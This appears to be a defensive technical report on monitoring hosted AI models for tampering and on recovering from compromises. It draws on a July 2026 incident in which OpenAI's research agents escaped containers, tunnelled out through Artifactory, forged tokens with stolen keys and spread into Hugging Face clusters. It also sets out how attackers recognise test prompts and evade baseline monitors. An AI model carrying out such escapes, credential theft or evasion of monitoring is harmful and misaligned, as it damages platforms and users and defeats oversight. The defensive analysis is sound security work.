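*AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model chooses instead of the text it writes, and detected a difference in all 630 pairs of model versions it tested. This method could suit models that mainly operate other software. But *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that tests based only on a model's output often do poorly at detecting realistic model swaps.

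A platform can afford to test every model it runs. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks with border inputs would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, or about $520 a year for 1,000 models. Each audit by Mei and colleagues cost less than $0.16 in requests but also took two to eight minutes on a GPU, so auditing 1,000 models once would take about 33 to 133 GPU-hours. An operator could run the hourly checks on every model and audit only those that look suspicious.

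### Combining weak alarms from 20 models

Suppose 20 models share an engine, and the operator tests each one daily at a 5% false-alarm rate. On an ordinary day, an average of one test will fire. If an attack on the engine raises each test's probability of firing to 0.3, an operator watching only one model would miss the attack on 70% of days and might dismiss an alarm as false, but an operator watching all 20 would expect about six alarms a day instead of one.

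The probability of at least k alarms among the 20 models is:

**P(at least k) = sum from j = k to 20 of C(20, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(20 − j)**

Here p is the probability that one test fires, and C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j models from 20. The table applies the formula to several rules, only as an illustration, and assumes that the 20 tests are independent.

| The operator investigates after | False-alarm rate (p = 0.05) | Chance of catching the attack (p = 0.3) |
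|---|---:|---:|
| At least 1 alarm | 64% | Over 99% |
| At least 3 alarms | 7.5% | 96% |
| At least 4 alarms | 1.6% | 89% |
| At least 5 alarms | 0.26% | 76% |
| At least 6 alarms | 0.03% | 58% |

Investigating every alarm would mean investigating false alarms on about 234 days a year. Waiting for five alarms in one day reduces that to about one day a year and still gives a 76% chance of catching an attack that day. If the attack continues and the next day's tests are independent of the first day's, the chance of catching it within two days is 94%.

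This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which may not hold because the models share an engine. Heavy traffic or a new processor could disturb many tests at once without any attack. In the most extreme case, all 20 tests would always fire together, and the pooled rule's false-alarm rate would be 5% instead of 0.26%.

The pooled rule is also sensitive to errors in the 5% figure. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a study of how to detect customers who try to copy a model by sending it many questions, advises providers to expect about twice as many false alarms as their tests are designed to produce. If each of the 20 tests had a 10% false-alarm rate, the pooled rule's false-alarm rate would be 4.3%, roughly 17 times the planned rate.

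Setting the threshold from past data is therefore safer. The operator can count how many tests fired together on each past day and choose a number that ordinary days rarely reached. This accounts for the links between models without the operator having to explain them. But it takes time, because an event with a daily probability of 0.26% happens only about once a year.

### Finding the component responsible

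When several alarms appear together, the operator can use the dependency graph to find the components that the affected models share. For each component, the operator compares the alarm rate among models that use it with the rate among models that don't.

In the invented example below, a platform has 60 models on two engines and two types of processor.

| | New processors | Old processors | All models |
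|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Engine A | 6 of 16 | 2 of 4 | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Engine B | 1 of 14 | 1 of 26 | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Both engines | 7 of 30 (23%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |

The engine is a much more likely cause than the processors, because among models on the same type of processor, those on engine A always have the higher alarm rate. The alarm rate is more than twice as high on new processors, but that may be because most of engine A's models run on them.

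If alarms had nothing to do with the engine, at least eight of the ten would fall on engine A only about 0.14% of the time. But an operator who compares 50 components this way has up to a 7% chance of finding at least one split this lopsided by luck.

The comparison fails when two components always occur together. If every model on engine A also used the new processors, the operator couldn't tell from the alarms alone which was responsible. The operator could run one copy of an affected model on engine A with an old processor and another on engine B with a new one, then send both the same prompts.

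Moving a model to a trusted engine can also show whether the fault is in its files. If the strange answers continue, the problem is probably in the weights, tokenizer or template. If they stop, the operator should check the original engine, its cache or the gateway in front of it.

If a component that serves every model on the platform is compromised, there may be no unaffected models to compare. Leshin and colleagues' method for comparing providers has the same limitation. It measures how far one provider's answers are from those of the other providers, then divides by the median distance for all providers. This makes a single unusual provider stand out, but a change that affects them all equally hardly shows. To detect such a change in its gateway, a platform would have to compare today's answers with last week's, or send some of the test prompts directly to the engines.

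Customers can't do much of this detection themselves. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of public evidence that AI systems have escaped control, points out that no single customer can see patterns across a provider's other customers, and that the provider has no duty to reveal them.

### Why an ordinary update looks like an attack

Replacing one engine with another can change many models at once. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five engines and a reference program, keeping the weights, prompts and hardware the same. On one set of school maths problems, a small DeepSeek model's score ranged from 61.9% to 78.5% depending on the software, but the scores of three Qwen models varied by less than half a percentage point.

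A harmless change to an engine can affect some models strongly and others hardly at all. An attack could be just as uneven, so an operator shouldn't wait for every model on an engine to trigger an alarm before suspecting the engine.

Hardware changes can trigger alarms too. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor reported a change at the provider Parasail. The company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware supplier.

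A change log helps the operator check possible common causes. If eight models change, and the log shows an engine update for those eight an hour earlier, the update is a likely cause. An update that reached only three of them can't have caused the changes in the other five. An alarm with no matching entry deserves more attention, though someone may have forgotten to record a change.

A change can be unsafe even if it was logged. During the attack on LiteLLM, an operator who installed version 1.82.8 might have logged it as a normal update. Anyone checking the log would have found the correct cause of any change, but it would have looked harmless.

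A comparison group provides better evidence. Before updating the engine, the operator keeps copies of several models on the old version, then sends the same prompts to these copies and to the updated models. If only the updated models change, the update is responsible. If both groups change, the cause is something they share, such as the gateway or file store.

The operator then has to check whether the update changed more than it should have, and can do this by building the new version from reviewed source code on an isolated machine and comparing its answers with those from production. Matching answers make it less likely that someone altered the production copy, but they don't rule out malicious code in the reviewed source, since both copies would contain it.

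The comparison also depends on tests that are sensitive enough. Anthropic tried new software on small groups of machines before wider release, but its evaluations didn't detect the 2025 faults. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and plans to run them continuously on its production systems.

### Attackers who avoid the tests

An attacker who changes only rare answers can escape almost all of these methods. Suppose a compromised engine alters answers only when a certain company's name appears, which happens in one request in 10,000. A sample of 200 ordinary requests has only a 2% chance of including an altered answer. Testing 20 models with 200 requests each raises the chance to 33%, but one strange answer among 4,000 wouldn't trigger a pooled alarm. The operator would need to check about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered answer.

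Replaying real requests on a trusted copy can work better than using fixed prompts, because customers may mention the company. But replaying requests can't reveal a backdoor in the weights, because the trusted copy has the same weights.

An attacker can also try to recognise test prompts and answer them as the unaltered model would. A request that contains only the letter "x" and asks for one token is easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this in their study of token probabilities, but note that a provider caught doing it would suffer more than one that had failed to announce an update. This risk to reputation does not deter an intruder.

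Test prompts are harder for an attacker to recognise when they look ordinary. Mei and colleagues used real conversations, code and maths problems, and needed only one answer to each. Selecting requests for checking only after the engine has answered them is even safer, because the attacker can't know in advance which ones will be checked. However, this requires keeping customers' prompts for a while, which creates a new privacy risk.

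Karvonen and colleagues warn against testing only at temperature zero, even though it removes the need for a shared seed. A dishonest service could give correct answers at that setting and altered ones at all others. An operator should therefore test with the settings its customers use, through accounts that look like customer accounts.

An attacker with access to the control systems could hide changes to the models by replacing the stored hashes, editing the change log or deleting alarms. A compromised gateway could also return the expected answers to every test prompt. The operator can make this harder by running the monitor from a separate account, on machines that the platform's administrators can't change, and keeping a copy of the baseline there. People still have to act on the alarms, which can arrive with too low a priority, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026.

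Some monitors replace their baseline regularly so that old updates don't keep triggering alarms. An attacker can exploit this by making changes gradually enough that each new baseline includes the previous change. *The Limits of Query Monitoring* found that a slow build-up of this kind sharply reduced detection by every method it tested. It recommends comparing current activity with an older reference period. An operator that tests model answers could similarly keep a baseline from the day it approved each model and periodically compare new answers with it.

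### How much of this researchers have tested

Researchers have tested most of the parts separately. Gao, Mei, Karvonen and their colleagues examined one service at a time. Leshin, Chauvin and their colleagues built monitors that watched many endpoints but made a separate decision about each. None of these researchers tampered with an engine shared by many models and then checked whether the combined alarms could identify it as the cause. The pooled test is statistically sound under its assumptions, but its 76% detection rate was not measured on a real platform.

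*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) comes closer to testing detection across a whole platform, although it uses system logs instead of model answers. Its best method for combining evidence was to link events that involve the same person or service, such as an unusual administrator action, a login to a production system and strange activity in a container. This method found 98% of attacks that crossed two or more layers of the system, but only 65% of those confined to one layer. A method that matches known attack patterns found 85% of the attacks that crossed layers and raised thousands of false alarms.

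Combining logs didn't help detect three kinds of theft whose only trace was an unusually large volume of data in one log source. Every method that kept false alarms manageable missed all three. Someone copying model weights out of storage could leave a similar trace, so *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends a specific alert for unusually large downloads from a company's model storage.

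## Limiting how far a compromise spreads and recovering from it

Even a good detection system usually detects an intruder only after they have got in. How much the intruder can reach by then depends on the barriers the operator has already set up. In July 2026, attacks by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems tested several of these barriers.

### Barriers around untrusted files

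The table combines OpenAI's report with Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), which analyzes Hugging Face's timeline. Delinea sells credential-management software.

| Barrier | Route it cuts | Route it leaves open | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virtual machine around each worker that opens untrusted files | From a container to the machine and its other customers | Secrets kept inside the virtual machine | Agents took over a virtual machine at OpenAI, then got out through an approved service |
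| No access to cloud credentials from workers | From a worker to the machine's identity | Secrets that the worker holds itself | Hugging Face added this afterwards |
| Restricted outbound traffic | Sending out stolen data and fetching commands | Any address still allowed | OpenAI's limits held until the agents found a flaw in the approved service |
| Separate credentials for each cluster | From one cluster to the next | Everything in the first cluster | Hugging Face lacked this, and one credential opened several clusters |
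| Rules against containers with full access to a machine | From cluster permissions to root access | Containers that need such access to work | Hugging Face lacked these and tightened its rules afterwards |
| A private connection to the main database, open only to listed addresses | From other internal machines to the database | Takeover of a listed machine | The barrier held |

Containers on one machine share its kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor to reach the host. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's research systems used a published Linux flaw to escape a container and gain root access to the underlying machine. The next day, OpenAI began requiring every workload in that environment to run in its own small virtual machine.

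Running the dataset worker in a virtual machine wouldn't have prevented the first theft at Hugging Face, because the worker kept passwords and tokens in its own settings, where the agents could have read them just as easily. A worker that opens untrusted files should hold only the credentials it needs for that job, ideally one that can only read one file and save one result.

Microsoft's *Restricting cloud metadata API access* describes two ways to keep a worker from collecting the machine's cloud credentials. The operator can block the metadata service with a network rule or, on Amazon's cloud, also limit how many network hops the service's replies may travel, so they reach the machine but not its containers. According to trackr.live, neither method covers containers that share the machine's network connection. Some system software also needs the metadata service, so operators have to test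 the block before applying it everywhere.

Restrictions on outbound traffic can fail through any exception the operator allows. OpenAI's test environment denied agents direct internet access but let them use Artifactory, a store for software packages. Artifactory could contact outside sites, and the agents exploited flaws in it to make it send requests for them. After the incident, OpenAI first blocked all outbound traffic from these workloads and later removed Artifactory from the environment.

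Storing many credentials together makes one theft much worse. Encrypting Hugging Face's store of 136 keys wouldn't have helped, because a cluster decrypts a secret for anyone with permission to read it. One was a reusable key for adding machines to the company's private network. Tailscale (2026), whose software runs that network, reports that the agents used it to add 181 machines over several days. Tailscale recommends its own alternative, which checks a program's identity with the cloud provider and leaves no long-lived key to copy.

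Some of Hugging Face's permissions were narrow enough to stop the agents without anyone having to answer an alert. Delinea counts 84 denied operations on the credential store and cluster keys. The agents were also denied every time they used the machines' cloud role to request changes to cloud resources. They made those requests in a test mode that changes nothing, so they may not have intended any damage, but the denials still show that the role lacked the permissions.

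### Fixed versions and signatures

Isolation limits what a bad file can reach. Hashes and signatures can stop a user from accepting the file in the first place.

OpenAI's agents made Artifactory save their own container image under a trusted image's name. Any program that requested the trusted image by name could then have received the agents' image, although OpenAI found no program that ran it. A program that requested the trusted image by hash, and checked the hash on arrival, would have rejected the substitute. NVIDIA (2026) describes this protection in its NemoClaw software, which checks the image's hash at every launch. NVIDIA's claim that a silent swap is "impossible" holds only if an attacker can't also change the approved hash.

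A hash identifies a file without showing who made it. For that, a developer can sign the model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a standard for model signatures, and Sigstore is a set of free signing tools that works with it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) and *Sentry* (2025) describe Sigstore's main steps. For the tax-law model, they would go like this:

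1. The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The developer logs in with an account she already has, such as a GitHub account. A Sigstore service called Fulcio issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a new signing key.
3. The tool signs the list with that key.
4. Sigstore records the signature in Rekor, a public log.
5. The developer publishes the signature alongside the model.

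A user's program hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the signed list. It then verifies the signature and the log entry, and confirms that the certificate belongs to the tax developer's account. Without this last check, the others give almost no protection, because an attacker can validly sign a malicious model under another account.

Hugging Face gives instructions for a similar check on container images in the Dell Enterprise Hub, a catalogue for companies that run models on Dell hardware. The example accepts a signature from any automated workflow in any of Hugging Face's GitHub repositories, so an attacker who could alter one of those workflows might be able to produce a signature that passes the check. Accepting signatures only from a specific repository and workflow would be safer.

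The signature also has to cover every file that affects the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack against the common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights. The attack worked through templates and other unsigned files. Signing the whole release and checking the signature whenever the model runs would stop the attack, but the researchers report that publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

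Compressing a model after it is signed creates another problem, which *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines. If the tax developer signs 16-bit weights and a platform converts them to 4 bits, the files that reach the processor no longer match her signature. The platform can sign the converted copy and record the original's hash, but users then have to trust the platform's conversion as well as the developer.

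An old version keeps its valid signature even after the developer finds a serious flaw in it. An attacker who controls a download site could therefore offer the old version as the current one. Rekor wouldn't reveal this, because it records who signed a file and not which site distributed it. Users need a current list of approved versions as well as a signature.

Publishers have adopted model signing faster than users have adopted signature checking. NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue with the OpenSSF standard. But according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators have to set up the signature check themselves when a server downloads a model. Red Hat, a business software company, distributes a tool that adds the check to containers with a particular label. The search of developers' code described earlier found no common pattern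 that checked a signature.

The main ongoing overhead is reading and hashing every byte. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up about 140 gigabytes. Assuming one process can hash two gigabytes a second, it would need 70 seconds. Eight processes could finish in about nine seconds if the disk could supply the data fast enough. The delay matters most to platforms that start extra copies of a model whenever traffic rises.

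### When an attacker controls the key or the build

A signature is only as trustworthy as the system that produces it, because anyone who holds the signing key can produce a signature that passes the check. The agents at Hugging Face used a stolen signing key to forge access tokens, which a service reads to decide whether to release a file. Model signatures are separate from these tokens but have the same weakness, although nobody has reported a forged signature on a Hugging Face model.

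Delinea points out that a token forged this way looks the same as a real one. There is also no record of the company issuing it. According to Delinea, investigators saw the forged tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets. But OpenAI reports that one of them opened a private file in a user's account, so Delinea's description seems too narrow.

An operator can keep a signing key inside hardware that uses the key but never reveals it, so an intruder can't copy it. But an intruder who controls the program that issues tokens can still use the hardware to sign anything. For this reason, trackr.live recommends putting a separate service in front of the hardware to check who each token is for and how long it lasts before approving it.

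Sigstore's short-lived keys leave little for a thief to steal later. Hugging Face took a similar approach to publishing in June 2026. *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced that automated build systems could upload models by proving their identity each time, instead of using a stored access token. In both cases, an attacker who takes over the build system can also use its identity. The tax developer could catch a false release by comparing the public log with her own list.

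A provenance record gives more detail about how a file was made. In SLSA, a widely used framework for securing software builds, the record includes the identity of the build service, its instructions and settings, and hashes of everything it used, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). A model's record could add hashes of the base model and training data, which would help a hub find derivatives whose developers never declared which model they started from.

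A compromised build service can write a false record or sign a true record of a build that an attacker has altered. Tech Jacks Solutions, summarising work by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports a failure of this kind in an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript tools. The attackers bypassed SLSA Level 3 protections, so a valid record no longer guaranteed a clean build.

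Repeating a build on a separate system gives independent evidence of whether the original was tampered with. Red Hat (2026) recommends designing builds so that anyone can rebuild a container image and get the same bytes. If an attacker altered only the original build service, the rebuilt image will differ from the original. The same test works for format conversion, which can produce identical weights each time. It is much harder to apply to training, because small differences in the order of calculations can change the result and a large model costs too much to train twice.

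### Checking the machine that runs the model

A signature check on stored files can't reveal that someone has replaced the serving engine. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) makes a similar criticism of checks that cover only the model and omit its libraries and drivers. Hardware attestation can cover that software. The details vary between processors, but a typical check goes like this:

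1. As the protected system starts, the hardware records hashes of its software where later programs can't rewrite them.
2. A customer, or a checking service that the customer trusts, sends the machine a random number.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the number, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report.
4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software.
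5. If everything matches, the checker releases the key that decrypts the weights, or the customer sends a prompt.

The GPU needs its own attestation report because the model's calculations run there. The reports cover the weights only if the approved software hashes them during loading and includes the hashes in a report. Someone outside the platform's control systems should check the reports, since an intruder who controls the checker could approve any software.

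A valid attestation report shows that approved software started on genuine hardware, but not that the software is free of flaws. An attacker who exploits the engine after the check may leave the recorded hashes unchanged. NEAR AI's confidential mode, for example, didn't keep requests private from an attacker who could run code on its server. Attestation also doesn't test the model's behaviour. If the operator approved a base model with a backdoor, its weights will still match the approved hash.

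How much protected hardware slows a service depends heavily on the workload. The machine has to run checks at start-up and encrypt data that moves between the main processor and the GPU. A service that constantly moves cached text between them will probably slow down more than one that loads its weights once and keeps everything on the GPU. An operator should therefore time its own models with the protection on and off, because a figure from another service may not apply.

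Some researchers want to extend these checks to a model's whole history. Atlas, a research system unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of attacks, combines trusted hardware with public logs from training onwards. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* proposes a simpler check when a server downloads a model. Operators could add this check without new infrastructure, and it would detect a replaced file but not a compromised engine.

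### What Hugging Face changed

In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face said it had fixed the flaws in its dataset loader, rebuilt the compromised machines, and replaced the affected credentials. It said it had also begun replacing other credentials as a precaution and had tightened the rules on which containers its clusters accept.

Over the next eleven days, the company also replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had never entered, according to Delinea's summary of its technical timeline. It shut down the connector whose shared credential had opened several clusters and began building a new one. More programs now prove their identity when they need access instead of storing a password. Hugging Face also promised tighter limits on where credentials can be used from, and tools to flag any that appear somewhere unexpected.

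These changes block most of the routes the agents took. If another dataset flaw lets someone run code on a worker, that worker should no longer be able to collect its machine's cloud credentials. But the worker will still open strangers' files, and neither account describes a repeat of the attack against the new defences.

### Stopping publication and revoking access

After a compromise, a hub operator's first job is to keep it from reaching more users. The operator can pause uploads, conversions and automatic releases in the affected area, and block downloads of versions known to be bad. It should also copy logs and disks before anyone wipes them. When OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken over an Artifactory server, it took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

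The operator then has to revoke whatever the intruder may have stolen, starting with any signing keys, because a thief could use them to replace revoked tokens. On 19 July, agents in a new test at OpenAI found an Artifactory signing key and code for forging tokens, which earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's cache. The new agents forged an administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. They ran on a different model from the agents that had stolen the key, so stopping the original agents would not have been enough.

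Replacing a stolen signing key doesn't immediately disable it. Services that check tokens often keep a copy of the matching public key, as trackr.live explains. A service that refreshes its copy every 12 hours could accept forged tokens for up to 12 hours after the key is replaced. The operator has to force every service to drop the old key, and should give new credentials only to machines it trusts, or the intruder may steal those too.

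### Finding the last trusted state

The operator next needs a version of each model from before the intruder could have changed it. The date of the first alarm is too late to use as the cutoff. At Hugging Face, the agents obtained their first secrets on 11 July, so a copy of the platform from that morning might already be suspect.

For an account with an exposed token, the last trusted state is the one before the token became public, which could be months before the intrusion. The 14 users' tokens that the agents collected were already public, so someone else could have found them first. OpenAI also reports that other agents used exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository in May, in what it considers unrelated activity.

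The hub can then compare the hash of every current file with a list of hashes from the trusted date. It has to recompute the current hashes from the stored files, because an intruder in the storage system might have changed a file without changing its recorded hash. The trusted list has to come from somewhere the intruder couldn't write to, such as an offline copy or a public log.

Checking three million models this way takes time, so the hub could start with the most downloaded. On Hugging Face, the top 1.5% of repositories, about 48,000, account for almost all current downloads. The hub could hold back the other repositories until it had checked them.

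Many files will differ from their earlier versions simply because developers keep publishing updates. A valid signature from the developer's own key can show that most of these updates are legitimate, provided the key was never on the compromised platform. For unsigned models, the hub has to either ask the owners to confirm their changes or restore the earlier version.

### Rebuilding

It is hard to be sure that a compromised machine has been fully cleaned. SANS, a security-training organisation, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The agents had left test code across its systems that investigators couldn't distinguish from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rebuilding let the company recover without first explaining every suspicious file.

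Delinea attributes much of this clean-up work to how Hugging Face stored its credentials. When many systems share one long-lived password, the operator can't easily prove which of them a thief entered, so it has to treat them all as compromised. Narrow credentials that expire would have reduced the clean-up even if the break-in had been the same. Delinea sells such credentials, but Hugging Face's decision to replace passwords on clusters that nobody had entered supports the argument.

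The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass credential replacement among the measures that worked, along with infrastructure that staff replace instead of repairing. The evidence is useful because it comes from a real attack, but it covers only one company, which had the staff to rebuild quickly.

A rebuilt system can still have the weakness that let the intruder in, or a related one. After taking Artifactory offline on 5 July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its security tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had used a different flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An operator should repeat the original attack against the rebuilt system and try related routes before reopening it to the public.

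### Recalling a bad model

Restoring the good version on the hub doesn't fix the copies that people have already downloaded. A useful notice to those users gives the hash of each bad version, the dates when it was available, and what it could do. Someone who ran a malicious pickle file has to replace any passwords stored on that computer, while someone who used a model with altered weights may need to review its answers.

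Pinning a model to a specific version makes a recall harder, because a program that requests the bad version by its hash won't pick up the repaired one. The hub can block the download, which at least produces an error, but a program with its own saved copy will keep running the bad model until someone changes the pinned hash.

The hub then has to find the models built from the bad version. It can start with the ancestry developers declare, though they can leave it out. A storage system like Xet, which stores identical chunks only once, could also help the hub find exact copies and models that reuse some of the same files. It would miss a derivative whose weights had all changed during fine-tuning, so the hub would also have to compare weights. The hub also needs to warn each derivative's developer and the platforms serving it, because the platforms may hold compressed copies with different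 hashes.

Even a company that controls every copy of a model can miss one when shutting it down. After the July intrusion, OpenAI set out to shut down the family of research models behind most of the attack. It reported that all their workloads were stopped and their weights locked by 23 July, and on 25 July it also stopped training and running models derived from the main one. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version that was still running with little traffic.
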